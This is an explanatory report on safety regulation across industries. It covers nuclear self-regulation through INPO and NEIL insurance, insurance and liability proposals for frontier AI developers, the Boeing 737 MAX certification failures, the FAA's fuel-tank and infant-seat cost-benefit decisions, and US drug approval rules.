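Reactor owners learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could damage all of them, through new rules, public opposition and shared insurance. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects good practices, and gives operators report cards and recommendations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how the industry tied these inspections to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses the inspection results to decide whom to insure and how much to charge.

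INPO is formally a private body, but plant owners have little choice about joining. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require on-site property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only NEIL currently sells this insurance, and it requires INPO membership.

INPO relies mostly on peer pressure but has turned to the regulator when that failed. In one case it passed damaging information to the NRC, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives. Trout reports that scholars of the system consider the NRC's power to revoke licences an important backstop, and that the constant threat of stricter regulation may be what keeps self-regulation working.

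Trout, drawing on case studies by Joseph Rees and others, calls the result unusually effective industry self-regulation. Bradley also credits cooperation among owners with improving safety and reliability. Reported safety events fell over a long period and reactors' output rose, which fits this view, but in the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience and some plants changed owners. Because every owner joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare with members and cannot tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

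Liability insurance alone had not been enough. Owners already had it in 1979, from a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers, which also monitors plants. The shared layer had existed since 1975, but owners did not police one another effectively until after the accident. Trout suggests that a mutual works better than an ordinary insurer when companies share a reputation, because a mutual's policyholders own it and gain from every loss it prevents. But shared interests can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

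### Proposals for frontier AI

Several writers want to adapt this system to companies that develop frontier AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and documentation, and suggests that a cap on liability could persuade companies to take part voluntarily. Price-Anderson is a weak precedent for voluntary participation, because reactor owners received the cap along with a compulsory licence, and the licence, not the cap, enforced safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) instead uses industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power as models for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up.

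Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says it did not fund his research, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and conditions more than make up for this, and if there is a failure for the insurer to correct. In frontier AI, he points to the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it.

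In his view, insurers do the most to reduce risk under these conditions:

- The customers are a few large companies, so detailed inspections are worth their cost.
- The policy covers catastrophes with high limits, so the insurer cannot afford to wait for accidents to learn from.
- The insurer is a specialist, preferably a mutual, and has little competition, so it keeps the benefit of any safety research it pays for.
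- The law on liability is stable, clear and strict, so companies gain more from preventing harm than from fighting lawsuits.

Without such conditions, insurers can make matters worse. Trout cites cybersecurity research finding that insurers hired lawyers who helped clients bury damaging information. He doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear on its own, because existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. He therefore proposes requiring major developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only, and barring them from using an insurer that they own individually. A mutual insurer that they own jointly could then inspect all of them, as INPO does for reactors.

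Price-Anderson spares victims from proving fault, but they must still show that the accident harmed them, which would be difficult. If the 5 million person-rem in the example reached 5 million people equally, the NRC's risk estimate implies 2,900 extra deaths from cancer. If a quarter of those people would have died of cancer anyway, the accident would account for only about one in 430 of their cancer deaths. No family could show that the accident had probably caused a relative's death. Much of the $26 billion in harm from radiation might therefore never lead to a successful claim, with or without a cap.

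AI could create similar problems. Trout notes that courts would struggle to attribute harm caused by interactions among many AI systems. Kierans and colleagues would hold developers responsible when others misuse their systems, just as nuclear operators are liable for third parties' acts if the operators' security was inadequate. That would settle who should pay, but a victim of a cyberattack might still have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without the AI system.

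Insurers also cannot cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance. In 2025 he thought that Microsoft or Alphabet could pay a judgment of that size from its own resources, but that it could bankrupt many start-ups. A shared layer of insurance would be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power because there are so few leading developers. Splitting $15 billion among 95 reactors comes to $158 million each, while splitting it among five AI companies comes to $3 billion each. The companies might have to raise that money just after an accident had frightened their investors.

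Insurers would also have to set prices without comparable accidents to learn from. Trout finds that they can usually price dangers they have identified but struggle with ones nobody has thought of. He accepts that no commercial policy can cover human extinction, and hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. He has proposed that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. Reactor owners pay no such charge for the protection they receive above $16.3 billion.

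## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

American law does not cap what an airliner's manufacturer must pay after a crash, whereas the Price-Anderson Act caps what reactor owners must pay after a nuclear accident. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make the 737 MAX safe. Under a system called delegated certification, its employees also did much of the safety checking on the regulator's behalf. Two MAX planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

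### How the FAA approves an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA separately authorises production, and each plane needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it.

For more than 50 years the FAA has appointed manufacturers' employees to do some of this checking. The agency has a limited staff, and a company's engineers know their own products best, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Delegation also saves time, because manufacturers do not have to wait for a government engineer to be available. Regulators in other countries delegate too.

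The present American system dates from 2005 and came fully into force in 2009. Under it, a unit inside an authorised company acts for the FAA. Boeing pays the engineers in its unit, although they are supposed to represent the government. Companies were meant to handle familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new or safety-critical ones. The FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. This division of work is safe only if the FAA knows which parts of a plane are new and dangerous, and it learns much of that from the manufacturer.

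Boeing also had less to prove than it would have for a new plane. The MAX was the 12th variation on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. It persuaded the FAA that a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warnings to deal with first, would be impractical and too expensive to install. Such systems had been common on newly certified airliners since 1982. The House committee thinks one might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

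### New engines and a promise about training

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to make it up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a new small plane was probably the right answer. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing changed its mind and launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines, in August 2011. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

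Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would cost airlines time and money. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $391 million. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

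The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and had to sit further forward and higher on the wing to clear the ground, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors of this type.

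### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

Several Boeing engineers noticed the danger, including some acting for the FAA. In 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Little of this information reached the agency, as the table shows.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a response within 4 seconds |
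| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | No evidence that the Boeing engineer who agreed to this on the FAA's behalf told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Officials agree within hours to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | An engineer acting for the FAA raises concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | The engineer does not pass them on |
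| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for conflicting sensor readings does not work on most MAX planes | The FAA learns of this after the first crash |

Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing did not have to report the 2012 simulator test, for example. Its engineers also worked under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding engineers who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

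The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020) put some of the blame on the FAA in its timeline of the certification. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the more powerful version of MCAS. But FAA employees involved in flight tests already knew about the change, according to Courthouse News, although the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. The agency had concentrated on features it considered riskier, including the engines and landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

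### The two crashes

The MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air plane, and on the next flight it gave false readings that triggered MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain did not record what they had done. The next day, 29 October, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

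After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines only when they asked. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

A rough calculation shows how that decision could have seemed reasonable. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, or about a one-in-eight chance in any three months. At 193 deaths per crash and $14.2 million per death, the expected harm over three months would be about $340 million. Judging by their later losses, grounding Southwest's and American's planes alone would have cost about $310 million over the same period, and airlines elsewhere owned many more.

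However, the FAA had little basis for confidence in its estimate, since a plane from a fleet of a few hundred had crashed within 17 months of the MAX entering service. The FAA could also have taken steps short of grounding, such as requiring pilots to practise an MCAS failure in a simulator. In January 2019 Boeing instead asked it to accept the lowest level of training, which only required pilots to read printed material. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

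### What Boeing saved and what it lost

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. China did not let it fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. By January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at nearly $19 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and building planes more slowly. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so the loss equalled the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 planes.

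In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to resolve a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. That sum included $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines, which overlaps with the compensation in Boeing's earlier estimate. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. In 2025 a judge let them drop the case under a second deal, worth $1.1 billion.

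The grounding also hurt airlines and suppliers. Southwest was reportedly losing about $2.3 million a day on its 34 grounded planes, and American $1.2 million a day on its 24. Boeing later compensated Southwest for some of its losses. Boeing stopped building the MAX in January 2020, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, announced 2,800 layoffs that month.

The $19 billion is better compared with the cost of simulator training than with the $7 billion Boeing saved by not designing a new plane, because a 737 with new engines could have been safe. Boeing has since changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. If Boeing was risking $19 billion to avoid a $391 million discount to Southwest, the gamble made sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 2%. Boeing may have expected other savings from avoiding the training, which would raise that threshold.

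Boeing's loss was almost four times the $4.9 billion that the Transportation Department's method would assign to 346 deaths. In the earlier example of a nuclear accident, the reactor owner would pay less than 0.5% of the damage, so Boeing had a far stronger financial incentive to prevent disaster. That incentive did not prevent the crashes, partly because the people making the decisions did not understand the risk. The chief project engineer who approved the more powerful MCAS told investigators he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found its failure catastrophic. After the first flight, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

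### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the plane's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions behind new and critical features, including those about how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates findings about those features. It also approves the company engineers who act on its behalf, and their managers face penalties for interfering with that work.

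These rules concern design, but Boeing's next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing workers had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

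The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX planes a month, so that Boeing would put quality ahead of speed. Before the crashes, Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, each time after reviewing the production lines. Going from 38 to 47 a month is worth $1.3–1.6 billion a year at Moody's old estimate of profit per plane. Boeing's shares rose as much as 3.7% when its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced the second increase.

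Unlike a fine for past failures, the FAA's cap on production gives Boeing a direct reward for better quality, and it is easier to adjust than a grounding. But Boeing's own manufacturing capacity also limits output. Ortberg said that "with our current safety and quality processes", Boeing's main MAX factory could not build the 57 planes a month that the company had once hoped for, so Boeing is adding a production line elsewhere. In September, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that slow wing production was delaying a steady rate of 47 planes a month. Boeing expects to reach 52 in 2027, according to tv3.lt's *Po metų vėlavimų*.

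### The MAX in late 2026

The FAA certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026 and the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Boeing had planned to deliver the MAX 10 in 2020, and Delta expects its first in 2027. The FAA (2026) states that for the MAX 7 it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, pilot alerts and other critical areas. It also required changes, including a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, whose original design could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

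Tougher certification was not the only cause of the delay. Associated Press' *FAA certifies Boeing’s new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) mentions technical problems, and Boeing also blames the pandemic. The wait probably cost Boeing less than a similar delay would cost the owner of a finished reactor, because its factories could keep building other versions of the MAX. Even so, airlines had 1,555 MAX 10s on order, over 30% of all outstanding MAX orders, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026).

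The MAX 10 is the first airliner the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, although Congress relaxed one of them. From the end of December 2022, the law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the sensor system and that the improvements go into the rest of the MAX fleet. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that certifying the MAX 10 triggered these conditions, which have deadlines in October 2027 and October 2029.

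Boeing has also recovered some of its delegated powers. The FAA took over the final checks on every new MAX in 2019 and on the larger 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA and Boeing began doing the checks in alternate weeks in September 2025 and reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume all of these checks, following what *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes as an eight-month safety review. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

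### Did delegation fail?

Critics of delegation can point to the engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA but withheld information from it. In a 2020 FAA survey, 54% of the agency's aircraft certification staff thought it did not delegate appropriately. An earlier case was the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that both the FAA and Boeing's representatives had missed critical flaws in the battery's design.

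Other evidence suggests that the FAA supervised Boeing badly and might have made the same mistakes without delegation. Its flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but the agency failed to pass this information on to its certification engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had overruled their experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. More government engineers would not have helped if managers had ignored them too. In early 2019, the FAA's draft review of MCAS found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

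In a statement published by AJOT, Republican leaders on the House committee said the inspector general's timeline showed that the FAA had followed its certification process but relied on assumptions that the agency and Boeing now had to reconsider. The Democratic staff thought that two crashes of a compliant plane proved the system was flawed. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the certification system effective and did not recommend ending delegation. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency responded in May 2020 with a plan to address the problems the committee had raised.

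The FAA was doing the final checks on every MAX itself when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines plane, and its inspectors did not catch the missing bolts. Taking work back from a manufacturer therefore does not guarantee that the regulator will do it better. This is weaker evidence about design approval, where a government engineer who had known about the 2012 simulator test might have asked why MCAS relied on one sensor.

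The evidence favours keeping delegation but requiring much more disclosure. Boeing's engineers had the expertise to find the problem, and some of them did. The system failed because they had no clear duty to tell the FAA and had good reason to fear their employer. The 2020 law addresses both problems, but nobody yet knows whether the FAA can enforce it. In 2021 the inspector general still doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future safety concerns at Boeing, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

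Aviation's wider safety record also makes it hard to argue that delegating certification to manufacturers is inherently unsafe. Manufacturers did much of this work between February 2009 and January 2025, and in that time no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, so the record does not show how much certification added to safety. It also excludes both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the planes, even though the FAA had certified the design.

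## Aviation rules on fuel tanks and child seats

The FAA also decides whether to require new safety equipment on planes already in service, and it publishes estimates of the costs and benefits when it does. It can estimate these more easily than a nuclear regulator can, because investigators keep detailed accident records, a crash does limited damage beyond the plane and its passengers, and suppliers can quote a price for the equipment. Even so, the agency had to guess some of the most important numbers in the two decisions described here. It required airlines to protect fuel tanks from explosions although it expected the costs to exceed the benefits, and it declined to require child seats for infants because it expected the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented.

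### Fuel tanks after TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York when vapour in its nearly empty centre fuel tank ignited. All 230 people on board were killed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) never identified the ignition source with certainty, but thought a short circuit outside the tank had probably sent too much voltage down the fuel gauge's wiring.

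Designers had relied on keeping sparks out of fuel tanks. Another approach, inerting, adds nitrogen to the tank until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. The FAA asked a group of manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators to study the options. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) put the cost of onboard inerting or fire-suppressing foam at $20 billion or more over ten years. The FAA expected fuel-tank explosions to cost $2 billion over the same period.

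A second group spent more than 50,000 hours on inerting alone. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) estimated that centre tanks near a source of heat, such as air-conditioning equipment, contained flammable vapour for 24–36% of operating time, compared with 2–4% for wing tanks. But the group expected inerting to prevent only about one accident worldwide in 16 years. It estimated that inerting might save 132 to 253 lives over that period, but warned that the nitrogen, which people cannot see or smell, might suffocate 24 to 81 workers. The group said it lacked the expertise to be confident about the danger to workers, and it left those deaths out of its cost-benefit figures. It recommended more research instead of a rule.

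Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chairman, said she was disappointed, according to FlightGlobal. A Thai Airways 737 had recently exploded on the ground in Bangkok.

| Year | Proposal | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Onboard inerting or foam | At least $20 billion | At most $2 billion |
| 2001 | Four inerting systems, worldwide | $9.9–20.8 billion | $0.22–0.44 billion |
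| 2005 | FAA's proposed rule, US planes | $0.81 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 2008 | FAA's final rule, US planes | $1.01 billion | $0.66 billion |

The gap narrowed mainly because the equipment became cheaper. FAA engineers built a simplified system that made nitrogen-rich air on board, and the FAA's *Fuel Tank Inerting* describes a successful flight test on an Airbus A320. Boeing developed its own version. The 2001 and 2008 estimates cover different fleets and periods. But even if American planes accounted for only half of the cheapest 2001 estimate, the final rule cost about a fifth of that half.

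The 2001 group assumed that other spark-prevention measures would stop 75% of explosions. If it had assumed 50%, as the FAA later did, the estimated benefits of inerting would have doubled, but inerting would still have failed the test by a wide margin. The group's conclusion was reasonable for the equipment it studied, but it would have been a poor reason to stop looking for something cheaper.

### How the FAA valued the final rule

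FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) limited how often high-risk tanks could contain flammable vapour and let companies choose how to comply. The rule affected about 2,700 existing planes and 2,300 new ones. For passenger planes, the FAA calculated the benefits as follows:

1. Planes with the new equipment would fly 303 million hours by 2042. At one explosion per 100 million hours, about three would explode without any safety measures.
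2. Measures to prevent sparks would stop half of these explosions, leaving about 1.5 for the new equipment to prevent.
3. Four in five explosions would happen in flight and kill an average of 142 people. The rest would happen on the ground and kill 14. At $5.5 million per death, and including the plane, the average loss would be $696 million.
4. Each explosion would also frighten people away from flying, at a cost to the industry of $292 million. That brings the total to nearly $1 billion per explosion, or $1.5 billion for all of them.
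5. Because the explosions would be spread over decades, the benefit in present value was $657 million at a discount rate of 7%.

Costs came to $1,012 million at the same discount rate. Installing and operating the equipment on an existing plane would cost an average of $213,000 over the plane's remaining life, including extra fuel.

The least certain inputs were the accident rate and the success of spark prevention. The FAA's 2005 proposal had assumed one explosion per 60 million hours. Most of the airlines and manufacturers that objected wanted one per 140 million, because there had been three explosions in 430 million hours. The FAA settled on Boeing's figure of 100 million, reasoning that safety measures introduced after 1996 had improved the recent record. The main airline association also argued that spark prevention would stop 90% of explosions. The table shows the rule's benefits in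 millions of dollars under these assumptions, to compare with its cost of $1,012 million.

| Explosion rate without safety measures | Spark prevention stops 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 60 million hours | 1,650 | 1,100 | 550 | 220 |
| One per 100 million hours | 990 | 660 | 330 | 130 |
| One per 140 million hours | 710 | 470 | 240 | 90 |

The FAA published the first three results in the middle row, and the others are scaled in proportion from those. The rule justifies its cost in only two of the 12 combinations. If spark prevention stops half of all explosions, the rule breaks even at a rate of about one explosion per 65 million hours. Three accidents are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below that, because a standard 95% confidence interval for three events in 430 million hours runs from about one per 50 million hours to one per 700 million.

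The evidence on spark prevention was more useful. The FAA kept learning of hazards that manufacturers had missed in their completed safety reviews, including a screw that could fall into an A320's fuel pump and cause a spark. Pumps designed to the strictest new standard produced an ignition source during a test. Sandia National Laboratories judged 50% a reasonable estimate of the effectiveness of spark prevention and 75% too optimistic, and the airline association gave no data to support an estimate of 90%.

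Raising the value of preventing a death to $8 million would increase the benefits only to $828 million. The Transportation Department's current figure of $14.2 million is worth about $9 million in 2007 prices, so the rule's benefits would probably still fall slightly short of its costs today. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits rise to $1,141 million, but the costs rise to $1,509 million.

The FAA adopted the rule anyway. It argued that a practical solution now existed for a catastrophic risk, and that there was about a one-in-four chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. Preventing a single in-flight explosion of a plane carrying 190 people by 2012 would have been enough for that. But the average benefit of $657 million already includes such outcomes, so this argument works only for someone willing to pay more than the average benefit to avoid a disaster. On the FAA's figures,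 the difference was $355 million. The agency also excluded as too speculative the possible benefit of avoiding a shutdown of air travel if people mistook an explosion for terrorism.

Cost still influenced which planes the rule covered. The FAA estimated the cost of preventing one death at $8 million for new passenger planes, $11 million for existing ones and about $31 billion for existing cargo planes, which it exempted. The cargo figure is so high because these planes carry only a small crew and the FAA heavily discounted deaths it expected decades later. NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker had complained in 2006 that the proposal left out cargo planes and most wing tanks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

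The FAA also made the rule easier for airlines to follow. It gave them nine years, so that mechanics could install most of the equipment during major maintenance that would ground the planes anyway. Airlines could have another year if they cooled parked planes with air from the airport, which keeps the tanks from heating up. However, the FAA refused to count the full revenue an airline would lose while a plane was grounded, because many of its passengers would fly with a competitor.

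### Seats for infants

American airlines let children under two travel on an adult's lap. Since 1979, the NTSB has asked the FAA to require a restraint seat for each child, because an adult may be unable to hold a child during turbulence or a crash. The FAA agrees that a restraint seat is safer, but objects that parents would have to buy another ticket and that some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

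The FAA told Congress in 1995 that requiring child seats for infants on planes would prevent at most five infant deaths in crashes over ten years, but cause a net increase of 82 deaths because some families would drive instead of flying. The NTSB thought the FAA had overestimated how many would drive. The FAA later planned to require the seats, which led three paediatric researchers to do their own calculation.

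Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, started with 6.5 million flights a year by children under two, counting each boarding separately. Between 1982 and 2001, 27.7 passengers died per 100 million boardings, 30% of them in crashes that someone survived. The researchers assumed that a restrained infant in such a crash had half the average passenger's risk of dying, and that an unrestrained infant had 2.5 times the risk of a restrained one. The number of deaths that seats would prevent each year is therefore:

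6.5 million × 27.7 ÷ 100 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.4

Other plausible assumptions gave results from 0.05 to 1.6.

Newman and his colleagues assumed that a family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it gave up. They set the family's risk per mile on the road at 0.3 times the average, because the parents would probably be sober, about 30 years old and often driving on rural motorways. If every family with an infant switched to driving, these inputs imply about 12.9 more road deaths a year and 5.4 fewer deaths in the air, a net increase of 7.5. Child seats would prevent 0.4 deaths a year, so the rule causes more deaths than it prevents if more than 5.4% of families switch.

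The threshold rises to about 13% if the average drive is only 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if the parents are average drivers. The FAA had predicted that about 20% of families would drive. At that rate, Newman and colleagues' main assumptions imply about one extra death a year, compared with the FAA's estimate of eight.

Nobody has measured how many families would switch. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a requirement in 2001 and dismissed the FAA's concern as unsupported by data. Newman and colleagues disagreed but made no estimate of their own. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an airline association official told an NTSB forum he knew of no data on how many infants flew on laps and how many in seats.

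The financial case against the rule holds even if no family drives instead of flying. Newman and colleagues estimate that, if a seat adds $200 to the cost of a round trip, the rule would then cost $1.3 billion per death prevented. At the Transportation Department's current value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the safety benefit is worth about $2.20 per round trip. Even if seats prevented 1.6 deaths a year, the benefit would be worth less than $9 per round trip.

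These figures exclude injuries, including those from turbulence. Newman and colleagues expected child seats to prevent few serious injuries and thought extra driving would cause many more. They also had to rely partly on car crashes to estimate how well the seats would work, although fire and smoke cause many of the deaths in survivable plane crashes.

Airline crashes have since become much rarer, which weakens the case for the rule. If the death rate were now a tenth of what it was and driving were no safer than before, child seats would prevent about 0.04 deaths a year. The rule would then increase total deaths if just one family in 300 switched to driving. The FAA's *Restraint Systems on Aircraft for Children Less Than Two Years of Age* (2011) still predicted that the rule would cause a net increase of 72 deaths over ten years.

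The NTSB argues that requiring child seats would also protect children in private planes and other general aviation, where accidents killed 622 people in 2003. It raised the issue again after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. Three infants were on their parents' laps, and one mother briefly thought her son had gone out through the hole. None of the three was seriously injured. CNN (2025) reports that the board renewed its call for a rule, and that an investigator described how severe turbulence threw another infant into an empty row behind its mother.

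Anthony Brickhouse, a crash investigator, told CNN that the FAA also considers the financial impact of safety rules and advised people to "follow the money". But it is unclear whether airlines would lose money if child seats were required. If 100 couples with infants buy 200 tickets today, and 20 of them start driving while the other 80 buy a third ticket for the infant, the airlines sell 240 tickets. The FAA's position is unusual for a regulator because it accepts blame for deaths that people can see in order to avoid deaths that nobody would trace to its decision. Bishai (2003) similarly contrasted identifiable tragedies in the air with a greater number of predictable car crashes.

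The United States still does not require child seats for infants on aircraft. The FAA's *Flying with Children* strongly urges parents to use an approved restraint, and airlines must accept one if the child has a paid seat. Safe Ride News' *Safer Airplane Travel With Babies and Young Children* (2026) advises parents who have not bought their baby a ticket to ask whether they may use an empty seat. The FAA's 1995 study found that letting families reserve a neighbouring seat whenever one was free would work far better than a requirement. This would cost airlines little, because nobody had bought those seats, but it would not protect infants on full flights.

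## Drug approval in the United States since 1962

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has had to test it on people and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. These tests produce better evidence than almost anything available to a nuclear or aviation regulator. The FAA, for example, had to guess how many lives child seats would save because nobody could run the experiment. But the evidence for a new drug takes years to collect, and both patients and investors have to wait for it.

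### Proof that a drug works

Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. They could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, reached American patients this way. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the market because she thought the tests were inadequate, but 1,200 American doctors had already received over 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had received it from American sources early in pregnancy.

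Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA and obtain the subjects' consent. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked as they claimed, which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's complaint that companies were charging high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. It had little to do with thalidomide, which the FDA had blocked on safety grounds under the old law.

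Drug applications became much longer. One company, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The FDA also reviewed the effectiveness of drugs it had approved before 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, almost a third, to be ineffective.

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. The success rates below come from *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020), which took most of them from an earlier study of trial records.

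| Stage | Who takes part | Usual length | Purpose | Chance of approval for a drug entering this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to 100 people, usually healthy | Several months | Find doses people can tolerate | 13.8% |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs that the drug works | 21.0% |
| Phase 3 | Up to several thousand patients | 1 to 4 years | Confirm benefit and safety | 59.0% |
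| FDA review | None | About 16 months on average in 2000–12 | Judge the evidence | 83.2% |

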